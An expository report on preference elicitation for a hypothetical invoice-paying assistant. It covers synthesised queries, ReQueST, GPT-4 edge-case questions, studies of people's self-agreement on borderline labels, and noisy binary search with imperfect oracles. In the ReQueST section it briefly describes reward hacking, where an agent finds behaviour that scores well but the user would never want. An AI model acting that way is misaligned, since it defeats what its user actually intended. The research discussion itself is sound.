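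Wang and colleagues let the learner invent any point and then show the person the most similar real case instead. The real case may be just as informative. The invented $650 invoice in the first example split the 62 surviving rules 30 to 32, and so does any real invoice for which all three facts hold and the amount is over $600 but not over $700, such as a $610 bill for office chairs from last March. But if the pool has few cases near the invented one, the nearest may be so far from the boundary that the assistant can already predict the answer.

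*Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification* (Schumann and Rehbein, 2019) compared this swap with showing people the invented case itself. It used a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (50 here) and can turn any such list back into a sentence. The learner had to separate positive from negative sentences about films, starting with only "good movie" and "bad movie". Much as Baum's algorithm did, it looked for points near its boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a positive and a negative point. But a point midway between two sentences now gave another sentence instead of a blur. The annotator then labelled either that sentence or the nearest of 1.2 million real ones.

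Schumann judged 500 sentences from each method in each of three runs, without knowing which method had produced each sentence. He could skip any that were neutral or made no sense. In the table, "new directions" means the learner jumped to a different part of the boundary for each question, and "one direction" means it took several steps the same way.

| Sentences shown | Skipped | Median time per sentence | Median length |
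|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, new directions | 28.1% | 1.4 seconds | 4 words |
| Invented, one direction | 20.9% | 1.9 seconds | 5 words |
| Nearest real, new directions | 34.2% | 4.1 seconds | 9 words |
| Nearest real, one direction | 35.8% | 4.1 seconds | 10 words |
| Real, closest to the boundary | 39.0% | 4.2 seconds | 10 words |
| Real, at random | 36.8% | 4.1 seconds | 9 words |

For the same number of questions, the nearest real sentences produced the best classifiers. Invented sentences from new directions were ahead at first but fell behind after about 200 questions, and those from one direction did worst. However, the invented sentences were clearly better for the same amount of the annotator's time.

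Much of the time was saved because the sentences were short. Typical examples were "the acting is excellent" and "a complete mess". The classifier was uncertain about these, but hardly anyone would find them difficult, so they made good questions. The method still sometimes invented sentences that a person couldn't label. One began "the plot is" and ended with a placeholder for an unknown word where the verdict should have been. The timings also come from a single annotator, who had helped to design the method, and from sentences of at most 15 words, which are quicker to read than, say, an invented invoice.

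### Inventing plausible behaviour

Reddy and colleagues applied the same idea to the behaviour of agents. Their method, ReQueST, invents short sequences of actions and asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It first learns from recorded behaviour what usually happens in the environment. It then searches for the sequence τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log *p*(τ),

where J(τ) measures how useful a label would be and *p*(τ) is how likely the sequence is according to what the method has learned about the environment. The designer chooses λ. If it is zero, the sequences may be incomprehensible to the user, as Lang and Baum's images were. If it is very large, ReQueST shows only ordinary behaviour, and the labels teach it little.

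ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn. One favours behaviour on which several models of the user's wishes disagree, another favours behaviour that the models rate highest, a third favours behaviour that they rate lowest, and a fourth favours behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far. Asking about the highest-rated behaviour can be useful even though the models already agree that it is good, because it can reveal *reward hacking*, in which an agent finds something that scores well but that the user would never want. Such a question could also bring up the whisky, which the invoice assistant would confidently pay for.

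In a simulated navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods did not learn to recognise any and failed 75% of the time. Programs played the users in all these tests, including one that again used handwritten digits, so that test could not show whether people could read the invented digits.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) used ReQueST with feedback from people to train agents in three-dimensional environments. The agents behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as is typical in reinforcement learning. The method requires people to recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states, which is easier for a fall from a ledge than for a payment that an accountant would object to.

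### Edge cases written by a language model

A language model can invent a case in words, without starting from a list of features. It could ask the owner about whisky bought for a client even though the assistant has no field for an invoice's purpose. The largest test of such questions in this report is the 2023 study by Li and colleagues, who called their approach *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE.

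"Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models" tested several ways of finding out what people want. Each of 388 participants spent five minutes using one method on one topic, which was either articles to read, the ethics of stealing bread, or valid e-mail addresses. Some answered questions from GPT-4, which wrote either edge cases to label, yes/no questions about general preferences, or open questions. Others wrote a description of what they wanted. For the articles topic, two more groups labelled real articles. One group's articles were chosen at random, and the other's were taken from 15 clusters in turn to cover different subjects.

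Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write the most informative edge case it could and to cover something that earlier cases had not. GPT-4 did not keep a list of candidate rules or calculate which of them an answer would rule out. Afterwards, the participants labelled a set of test cases, and GPT-4 used what each person had said earlier to estimate the probability that they would answer "yes" to each case. Li and colleagues measured how much probability it gave to the person's actual answers, and how quickly this improved over the five minutes.

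| | Articles | Stealing bread | E-mail addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 121 | 84 |
| Test cases | 16 | 28 | 54 |
| GPT-4's questions that significantly beat no information | All three kinds | All three kinds | Edge cases only |
| Significant gain over the other methods | Yes | No | Yes |

On all three topics, open questions did at least as well as every method that didn't use questions written by GPT-4. This is some evidence against edge cases being the best thing to ask about. Asking about someone's hobbies is a quicker way to learn what they like to read than having them judge one headline after another. But for e-mail addresses, where the difficulty lies in odd details, only questions about edge cases significantly improved on GPT-4's own guesses.

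Part of the advantage of GPT-4's questions was that they brought improvement quickly. The improvement then levelled off, so a longer interview might have added little. In the version published in 2025, Li and colleagues report that the advantage after the full five minutes was not always significant. The study also does not show that invented cases beat well-chosen real ones. Li and colleagues made that comparison only for the articles, and they chose the real articles for variety rather than uncertainty, though choosing by uncertainty made no significant difference in trial runs with simulated users.

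Participants generally found answering the questions less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially if they only had to label cases or answer yes or no. Those who wrote descriptions also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. For the articles, they rated their coverage of the important points at 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For stealing bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

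In the e-mail task, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted "user@domain.edu" in the test. The participant had probably not thought of universities, though they may have changed their mind on seeing the address. Asking about one edge case during the five minutes would have brought up the omission. On average, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions of valid addresses than without them, though this may be chance.

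### Later models and simulated users

Li and colleagues later repeated parts of the study with other models. Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights, did about as well as GPT-4 on the articles, both at asking questions and at predicting answers. However, it tended to keep asking about the first interest a user mentioned. After one user said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten questions. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a preparation for emergencies. Like the assistant that asked only about goods, it kept exploring one part of the concept and neglected the rest.

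GPT-4o made predictions from the conversations that GPT-4 had held. Open questions still did significantly better for the articles, but they did worse for the e-mail addresses. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's sensitivity to careless answers. One user answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, and later accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4o had predicted that the user would reject this address, while GPT-4 had correctly predicted that the user would accept it. But the user may have meant that a full stop is optional, in which case the two answers are consistent and the question was unclear. An edge case such as "user@domain" would have been harder to misunderstand.

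All three models are now old. A current one would probably write questions that are more varied and less confined to one subject, but some people would still forget about .edu addresses.

*TO-GATE* (2025) trains a model to ask clarifying questions and summarise the responses, and compares it with an earlier model fine-tuned only on successful conversations. Its users were written personas, and GPT-4 supplied the reference answers. Such tests are easier to run than tests with people, but their results may not carry over to people. In Li and colleagues' experiments, tests with simulated and real users agreed on which methods worked better for articles and e-mail addresses, but not for moral questions. A simulated user may also have much better access to its preferences than a person does. If so, these tests could not show whether a question reminds people of something they had overlooked.

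A language model can also look for edge cases in real data instead of writing them. In *Co-DETECT* (2025), one model labels a collection of texts according to the user's instructions and flags those that the instructions do not settle. A second model then groups the flagged texts into general types of edge case. The tool's developers tested it with experts who brought their own texts, although five of these participants were co-authors. Of the participants, 80% said they normally found edge cases by reading through part of the data themselves, and 70% already knew of some in the texts they had brought. For the invoice assistant, a search like this through last year's invoices could find the whisky if the model reads the invoices themselves and not just the four recorded facts, but it could not find a kind of invoice that the firm has yet to receive.

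### Checking an invented case before asking

Before the owner sees an invented invoice, the assistant can check it in four steps.

1. Write the invoice out in full, as she would see it, and have a second model list the facts it contains. If the list does not match the facts the assistant intended, the invoice is garbled or misleading, and the assistant should rewrite it or drop it.
2. Compare it with the most similar real invoices. If it combines facts that have never occurred together, look for a reason to think that they could. The electricity bill with a purchase order fails at this point.
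3. Look for a real invoice that splits the surviving rules about as well, and use that one if it exists. The $610 bill for office chairs can replace an invented invoice for $650.
4. Write down what the assistant would conclude from "inside" and from "outside". If she could easily give either answer for some other reason, such as a suspicion of fraud or a different reading of the question, change the case until that reason is gone.

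An invoice can pass all four checks and still be unclear to her, so the assistant should also offer "I can't say" as an answer and not eliminate any rules when she chooses it.

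## How consistently people label borderline cases

An "I can't say" option helps only if the owner notices that an invoice is unclear to her. She might accept it without hesitating today and refuse it just as readily next week. The assistant can detect this by measuring her *self-agreement*, how often she gives the same label to the same case on different occasions. Psychologists have measured self-agreement for everyday categories since the 1970s, and more recent studies have measured it for moral choices and annotators' labels for texts.

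### Everyday categories

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then asked them again a month later. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their answers. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that 17% of all answers went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions. These figures include the clear cases, so the rates for borderline items were higher.

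Hampton reanalysed these answers in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" rises with an item's typicality, mostly along a single curve. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) describes a model that would produce such a curve. In the model, people compare an item with their idea of a typical member and say "yes" if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Both the perceived similarity and the threshold vary a little from day to day, which makes no difference to a chair but can move bookends across the threshold. The model also explains why people take longer to decide about items near the boundary.

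People can also disagree with each other while each giving consistent answers. When Hampton and colleagues asked students twice whether chess is a sport, 58% of the answers were "no". If every student had answered at random with those odds, only 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% would have given the same answer both times. But 83% did, so most of them had a fairly settled view.

### Do people know when they are unsure?

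Hampton and colleagues also tested whether people can tell which items they will waver on. They gave 62 students the same 132 items twice, two weeks apart. One group had to answer "yes" or "no". The other could also say "maybe", and was told to give a definite answer only when confident. If people could recognise their own unclear cases, the definite answers should have been more stable than the forced ones, but they weren't. The forced answers were 83.2% consistent. The "maybe" option gave the other group two boundaries instead of one, between "definitely yes" and everything else and between "definitely no" and everything else, and their answers were 83.6% consistent on average across the two.

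The "maybe" option still reduced complete reversals. The reported percentages imply that about 7% of the answers in the "maybe" group changed from a definite "yes" to a definite "no" or the reverse, compared with 17% of the forced answers. A learner that eliminates rules only after definite answers should therefore make fewer irreversible mistakes.

People reported being unsure more consistently about facts than about categories. In another experiment, in which students answered the same questions twice, a week apart, adding an "unsure" option raised consistency from 82% to 90% for general knowledge but made no difference for categories. Students who were unsure about a fact were unsure again 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for a category. The owner can therefore probably report more reliably that she doesn't know whether a plumber finished the job than that she has no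 settled view about paying for whisky.

### Stricter, or thinking of something else

Verheyen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of doubt about what counts as a sport. *Degree vagueness* is doubt about how much effort is enough. Someone who thinks of sport as physical effort, for example, may hesitate over whether hiking takes enough of it. *Criterial vagueness* is doubt about whether to look for effort or competition, and someone who looks for competition will include chess and leave out hiking. Researchers had usually assumed that people who changed their own answers had only become stricter or more lenient.

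Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 students twice, a month apart, whether 132 mostly borderline items belonged to various categories. The students changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories, such as fish, and 19% for improvised ones, such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight items, including goldfish, hammers and people (as things to rescue from a burning house), got the same answer from every student both times.

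A statistical model then sorted the students into two groups for each category, based on which criterion fit their answers better. On the second occasion, 73% of the students were in a different group for at least one of the six categories. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a student whose answers fit both criteria could be put in either group. But the result suggests that one person can hold more than one version of a concept. The owner would be an example if she thinks of the burst pipe one day and of her accountant the next. An assistant that models her as having a single rule with an uncertain boundary can't represent her switching between two versions.

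### Who should get the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 scenarios, and people could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, three meant to be easy to decide and three meant to divide people. The researchers swapped the patients' sides and reordered their details to make the repeats harder to recognise.

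The first study recruited 30 people and the second 82, but the results include only those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. Boerstler and colleagues define *response stability* as the share of times a person gives their own more frequent answer, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. In the second study, each repeated pair appeared twice per session and up to 20 times in total.

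| Pair in the second study | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 5 seconds |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 5 seconds |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 6 seconds |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 7 seconds |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 7 seconds |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 6 seconds |

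In the pair that divided people most evenly, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The other would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but was obese and had waited only three years. On the controversial pairs, individual stability ranged from 50%, no better than chance, to 100%. Only five of the 52 people always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs. The first study gave similar results for the easy pairs. Stability on its other pairs was 89.7% to 95.3%, but two of them turned out not to be very controversial.

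People don't seem to have changed their answers because they were rushing. On the controversial pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took a median of eight seconds, compared with six for the rest. The number of details to compare doesn't explain the changes either, because answers to one easy pair were 99.0% stable even though the two patients differed in all five details. Among the controversial pairs, stability was lowest when the weights a person seemed to give each detail made the two patients nearly equal. These pairs are closest to that person's boundary, so a learner has the most reason to ask about them.

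This last finding is partly circular, because Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Anyone who switches between two patients when the pair is repeated will therefore appear to value them about equally.

They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used data from all sessions, while one session gives too few answers to fit a model exactly. Even for artificial participants that followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. So more than half of the disagreement between one person's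 models would have appeared even if that person had been perfectly consistent.

### What 86% stability means

Someone with a stability of 86% does not give matching answers 86% of the time. Two answers match if both are the person's usual answer or both are the unusual one. If the occasions are independent, the chance of this is

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76.

If the assistant asked an owner like this about each borderline invoice twice, she would give the same answer both times for about three in four of them. The average for a group is somewhat higher, because very consistent people raise it more than inconsistent people lower it. With the spread that Boerstler and colleagues found, the group average is roughly 80%.

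Stability also tends to be higher when there are fewer answers. Someone who tosses a coin each time will have an average stability of 75% after two answers, 62% after ten and 59% after 20, since one side usually comes up more often by chance. The share of pairs of their answers that match averages 50%, however many answers they give. This share is therefore the better measure for a user who will answer only two or three times. The 12% of changed answers in the furniture experiment also comes from comparing pairs, so the comparable figure for this owner is 24%, not 14%.

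### When the way of deciding shifts

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of the kidney study, with eight details per patient and up to five sessions about two days apart. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. A person with those rates would give different answers to the same pair in two sessions 11% to 32% of the time.

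Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient. Close decisions were again the least consistent, this time with weights estimated only from pairs that were not repeated, which removes the circularity. People who considered more details were also less consistent.

Keswani and colleagues found signs that how people decided had changed too. They fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and measured how far two models of the same person agreed beyond chance. Agreement tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The correlation is still useful evidence of real change, because the error from fitting a model to one session's answers should not depend on the time between sessions.

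They then split the participants at the median on both measures.

| Answers | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important detail |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | The same, starting from more complex models |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Went on weighing many details |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Weighed many details and kept changing their weights |

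Programs that learned from these answers did worst on people who were unsteady in both respects. One type of model, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the steadiest group. It also made more errors for them as the number of questions since the training session grew. This increase was statistically significant when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session, and just short of significant when it was trained on the second.

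A person who considers fewer details by the fifth session may be tired, or may have worked out which ones matter. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue. They conclude that researchers can't tell which it is from choices alone and also need to collect people's reasons.

### Telling a slip from a change of mind

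The owner may label an invoice differently the second time because she pressed the wrong button, finds the invoice unclear, or has changed her mind. Two answers a month apart aren't enough to tell which, but other study designs can reveal more.

| Design | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| Let people take back an answer at once | Slips they notice |
| Repeat clear cases as well as borderline ones | How often they slip in general |
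| Repeat cases within a session and again much later | Wavering, which appears within the session, and changes of mind, which take time |
| Ask for reasons when two answers differ | A new criterion, or the same one applied more strictly |

The second kidney study used the first two of these designs. People had to confirm every choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time, even on controversial pairs. On the easy pairs, they departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time. Slips can therefore explain only a small part of the 12% to 14% rate on the controversial pairs, unless people slip much more often on hard questions without noticing.

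Someone who wavers switches back and forth between labels, while someone who has changed their mind switches only once. Telling the two apart takes many answers. Over four occasions, a person who is evenly torn will switch once or not at all half the time, and so will seem to have changed their mind or never to have been in doubt. A designer should therefore pool several cases and compare answers given a short time apart with answers given a long time apart. If answers an hour apart differ as often as answers a month apart, the person is wavering. If answers differ more often as the gap grows, the person's opinion is probably drifting.

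Memory can distort this comparison, since people may repeat an answer because they remember it. In the first of Hampton and colleagues' experiments, 13 of 32 students said they had tried to recall their answers from a week earlier, but this had no significant effect on their consistency. Trying to recall answers might affect consistency if the gap were only an hour.

### Annotators who label the same text twice

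In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had annotators repeat their work in four language tasks. The annotators contradicted themselves often enough to cast doubt on the common assumption in the field that labels vary between people but not within one person.

How often people agree with their own earlier labels depends greatly on what they are labelling. The only annotator in *Correction as Annotation* (2026) marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which the same formulas recur. Weeks or months later, and without a record of earlier decisions, the annotator gave the same phrase the same part of speech 99.3% of the time. The paper calls its figures an upper bound, because people are most consistent on repetitive text. An assistant that tests a person's consistency by asking again only about routine invoices would get a similarly inflated result.

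Studies often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the owner accepts 95% of invoices, two random sets of labels in that proportion would match 90.5% of the time, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators checked 90 descriptions of video clips twice for 24 types of error. For Italian, kappa was 0.66 for English-sounding wording but only 0.19 for a missing name. Whether a name is missing hardly seems vague, but the annotators had to spot the errors themselves and may have overlooked different ones each time. Asking directly about one invoice largely avoids this problem.

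In some studies, the changes in labels follow a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each, then do it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places both times but named the segments differently. The sequence of functions was similar but shifted by one step. Random slips would not produce this shift, though the result comes from a single reader.

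Two annotators in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) scored 250 texts for subjectivity twice. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68, than with their own first scores. Something they shared, such as their understanding of the scale, seems to have changed between the rounds. Part of the improvement in agreement may be statistical, since the texts included some on which their first scores had differed widely.

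People can also disagree with their own earlier labels because they have learned from the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026), 25 people each labelled 30 dialogues for attempts at social influence, went through about 175 others, and then labelled the first 30 again. The second time, experts listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences per dialogue, up from 2.28, while non-experts listed about as many as before. Practice may not be the only reason, because the annotators had also attended a question-and-answer session about the task. In a case like this, averaging the old and new labels would mix the better labels with worse ones.

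### Measuring one user's self-agreement

The invoice assistant can estimate the owner's self-agreement with 15 cases and 30 extra questions, spread over about two weeks.

1. Choose ten invoices near the suspected boundary and five well away from it, including some she would refuse. Judge which are near from her answers about other invoices, to avoid the circularity in the first kidney study.
2. Tell her that some invoices will come back and that she should judge each one afresh, but don't mark the repeats. Use old invoices, so that no answer triggers a payment.
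3. Repeat each invoice once later in the same session and once at least a week afterwards. Change the order of the details and the invoice number, but nothing that could affect her decision. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a similar method with pairs of texts, reversing their order after a long delay. It also included pairs of identical texts to check that annotators were paying attention.
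4. Let her take back an answer immediately, and record "I can't say" as an answer of its own.
5. Calculate the share of matching answers separately for near and distant cases, and for the same session and the later one.

Mismatches on the distant cases suggest slips or a confusing display, which the designer should fix before relying on any of her answers. If only her labels for the near cases differ, and they differ within the session, those invoices are unclear to her. If those labels match within the session but differ a week later, she may have changed her mind, and the assistant should ask her why.

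Ten cases give only a rough estimate of how often a person agrees with their own earlier labels. Eight matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, and ten out of ten are compatible with a rate as low as 69%. The assistant can narrow the range by occasionally repeating a case during normal use.

The result also limits how well any rule can predict her answers. If 76% of her answers near the boundary match, and she is wavering rather than changing her mind, she gives her usual answer about 86% of the time. Even a rule that always predicted her usual answer would then appear wrong on about one borderline invoice in seven.

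## Learning from wrong, missing and comparative answers

The assistant found the right spending limit among 1,024 possibilities with ten questions because the owner answered all of them correctly. Here, an answer is wrong if it differs from the one she would settle on after reflection. A single wrong answer would have ruled out the right limit. If 20% of her answers are wrong, the chance of ten correct ones is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

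It could instead ask each question several times and follow the majority. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. A search of ten questions therefore succeeds 33% of the time with three answers to each question and 55% of the time with five. To reach 95%, the assistant needs up to 15 answers to each question, or 150 in all. It can move on once eight answers agree, which lowers the average total to about 100.

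Questions must be repeated far more often when the error rate is near 50%. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), the number of repetitions that guarantees a correct search grows with 1/(½ − *p*)², where *p* is the error rate. An owner who is wrong 40% of the time would have to answer each question nine times as often as one who is wrong 20% of the time.

### Thirty-six questions instead of ten

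A better method keeps every limit. The assistant starts by giving all 1,024 limits the same weight and asks about a $513 invoice, which divides the total weight in half. If the owner accepts, the limits of $513 and above get 80% of the weight and the lower ones get 20%. The assistant next asks about a $705 invoice, which divides the new weights evenly. If her first answer was a mistake, her later answers will tend to move the weight back below $513.

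An answer that is wrong with probability *p* carries at most 1 − H(*p*) bits of information, where H is the entropy formula from the scoring of cases. With 20% errors this is 0.278 bits, so finding one of 1,024 limits, which requires 10 bits, takes about 10 / 0.278 = 36 questions. The same calculation gives 19 questions for 10% errors, 84 for 30% and 344 for 40%. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) explains the formula by comparing the search to sending a message over an unreliable line, where the limit is the message and each answer is a bit that the line may flip.

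The formula is exact only in the long run, as the number of candidates grows. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, quote a guarantee for a method that Burnashev and Zigangirov published in 1974. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs on average at most

(log₂ *n* + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*)) / (1 − H(*p*))

questions for *n* candidates. For the 1,024 limits, 20% errors and 95% reliability, that is (10 + 4.3 + 2) / 0.278, or about 59. A lower bound in the same paper implies that no method can average fewer than about 31.

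A designer should not choose a method by its growth rate alone. In theory, the number of answers needed grows more slowly for one earlier method than for plain repetition, but Gretta and Price estimate that this method would overtake repetition only with more than 10 to the power of 10¹¹ candidates. In their experiments, repetition beat the earlier method, and their own weighting method beat both. With a billion candidates, the weighting method needed less than half as many answers as repetition.

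### Mistakes that come back

All these repairs work only if each new answer has its own chance of being right, so they fail against persistent errors. If the owner refuses the $650 electricity bill because the purchase order makes her suspect fraud, she will refuse it again tomorrow for the same reason.

Suppose she always mislabels 10% of invoices and slips at random on one in nine of the others. Her overall error rate is again 20%, but the majority of three answers is now wrong 13.1% of the time, and the majority of five 11.0%. No amount of repetition brings this below 10%. Checking whether she agrees with herself won't reveal the repeated mistakes either, because she makes them every time.

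Errors can also be partly predictable without being identical. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) studies a search that checks each step and moves back if a check fails. When earlier errors make later ones predictable, several successful checks in a row are less reassuring than they would be if errors were independent, and an analysis has to consider the whole sequence of errors.

Angluin and colleagues conclude that a learner facing persistent errors has to compare answers to related questions. They cite Ron and Rubinfeld, who showed that finite automata can be learned approximately even when a large share of the answers are persistently wrong, provided the errors are random. For the electricity bill, a good related question is about office chairs at $650, because it tests the same limit without raising the suspicion of fraud. Asking about a $650 gas bill with a purchase order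 would probably produce the same mistake, because people's errors tend to have causes that similar cases share.

### Noise that grows towards the boundary

A fixed error rate of 20% is also too simple, since people contradict themselves most about close cases. Suppose the owner's limit is $500. She answers at random about an invoice for exactly that amount, and her chance of giving the right answer rises by one percentage point for every $10 between the invoice and the limit.

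| Distance from her limit | Chance of a right answer | Bits per answer | Answers for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 90% | 0.53 | 3 |
| $100 | 60% | 0.03 | About 65 |
| $10 | 51% | 0.0003 | About 6,800 |

A binary search moves towards the bottom row of this table. Near the limit, each time the distance halves, an answer gives about a quarter as much information, so the next halving takes about four times as many answers as the last. The saving from 369 questions to nine depended on every halving taking the same number of answers.

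Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, describe how quickly answers deteriorate with a number κ. If *x* is the amount of an invoice and θ is the limit, the chance of a right answer exceeds one half by roughly

*c* × |*x* − θ|^(κ − 1).

With κ = 1, the chance jumps at the limit, so even the closest answers are informative. With κ = 2, it rises in a straight line, as in the table. Higher values widen the zone where answers are almost random.

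They measure success by *excess error*, how much more often a rule disagrees with her answers than the best possible rule would. For κ above 1, the excess error after *n* answers falls no faster than

- *n*^(−κ/(2κ − 2)) with chosen cases
- *n*^(−κ/(2κ − 1)) with random cases.

With κ = 2, the excess error falls as 1/*n* for chosen cases and as 1/*n*^(2/3) for random ones. Leaving out constant factors, reaching an excess error of 1% takes 100 chosen answers or 1,000 random ones, and reaching 0.1% takes 1,000 or about 32,000. Each tenfold cut in the error therefore takes ten times as many chosen answers. With κ = 1, the error for chosen cases can fall exponentially, so each extra digit of precision takes about the same number of additional questions. As κ grows, both rates approach 1/√*n* and the advantage of choosing disappears.

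Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely value in practice, because even small measurement errors smooth out a jump. They also give rates for boundaries that depend on several measurements. If the owner's rule is a moderately smooth curve in two of them, such as the amount and the days until payment is due, reducing the excess error to 1% takes about 1,000 chosen answers or 10,000 random ones.

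These figures are less discouraging than they look, because excess error gives little weight to a misplaced limit where the owner is nearly undecided. The assistant also does not have to ask about the exact limit. In *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, the same two researchers divide the questions among three slightly shifted grids of evenly spaced amounts. At most one grid can have a point very close to the limit, so the other two avoid the noisiest questions.

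Gretta and Price let the learner search for the point where the chance of a "yes" crosses any level the designer chooses. An assistant that spends money could look for the amount its owner accepts 90% of the time, which is $100 in the example. Getting within the same small margin of the target probability takes a little over a third as many answers at 90% as at 50%.

Another option is to leave the closest cases undecided. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) points out that a learner should stop asking about regions where both labels are almost equally good, but cannot easily recognise them. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the finished rule abstain on hard cases and regains an exponential reduction in the number of questions. However, it uses a different measure of success, in which the penalty for abstaining is slightly smaller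 than for guessing at random. For the assistant, abstaining would mean passing the invoice to the owner, so it would ask fewer questions while learning but have further questions later.

### Four models of an imperfect oracle

Other researchers make more specific assumptions about how an oracle fails. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, let it decline to answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, assume it declines at first and later works out the answer.

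| Model | What the oracle does | What the learner can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable boundary (Blum and colleagues) | May answer wrongly or "don't care" near the boundary, where no real case ever falls | Learns regions bounded by two flat surfaces, and some monotone DNF rules |
| Malicious answers (Angluin and colleagues) | Gives persistent errors, or persistent "I don't know" answers, on a limited set of cases that an adversary picks; counterexamples are always right | Learns monotone DNF rules exactly, with time that depends on the size of that set |
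| Abstention (Yan and colleagues) | Declines more often, and may also err, near the boundary | Finds the boundary from the labels, the abstentions or both |
| Epiphany (Huang and colleagues) | Declines every case in some region until it suddenly understands the whole region | Learns as usual, after an extra wait of about 1/β questions |

The condition that no real case is unclear suits a learner that makes up its own questions. People could not label Lang and Baum's blurs between two digits, but nobody would write such a digit. The owner's invoices do not meet the condition, because an unclear case actually occurred when the plumber repaired a burst pipe without a purchase order. A designer can check the condition by having the owner label some real invoices twice. If she contradicts herself, the guarantee does not cover all the invoices the assistant will handle.

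The adversary in the second model seems harsher than any user, but the model's other assumptions make learning easier. Angluin and colleagues treat the wrong answers as exceptions to the real rule. An automaton or a decision tree can include a few exceptions by growing slightly larger, so any method that learns such rules from correct answers can be adapted to handle errors. The counterexamples then show which exceptions are false. This works if the owner misreads three invoices, but if she misunderstands what "delivery confirmed" means, she will mislabel every invoice that depends on it. For some kinds of rule, the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of mislabelled cases.

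It is also a lot to expect someone who sometimes gives wrong labels to always give correct counterexamples. This is more plausible if the labels and counterexamples come from different situations. The owner may answer a hypothetical question carelessly and still correctly object when the payment appears on her bank statement. But she will not notice every wrong payment, and the model requires her to find a counterexample whenever one exists.

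In the epiphany model, the oracle is unsure how to label a whole group of cases. Huang and colleagues give the example of someone who is sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball and can't decide about a page selling basketball jerseys. Each new page of this kind has a probability β of making them settle the question, but showing the same page again has no further effect. Once they settle it, they label all such pages correctly.

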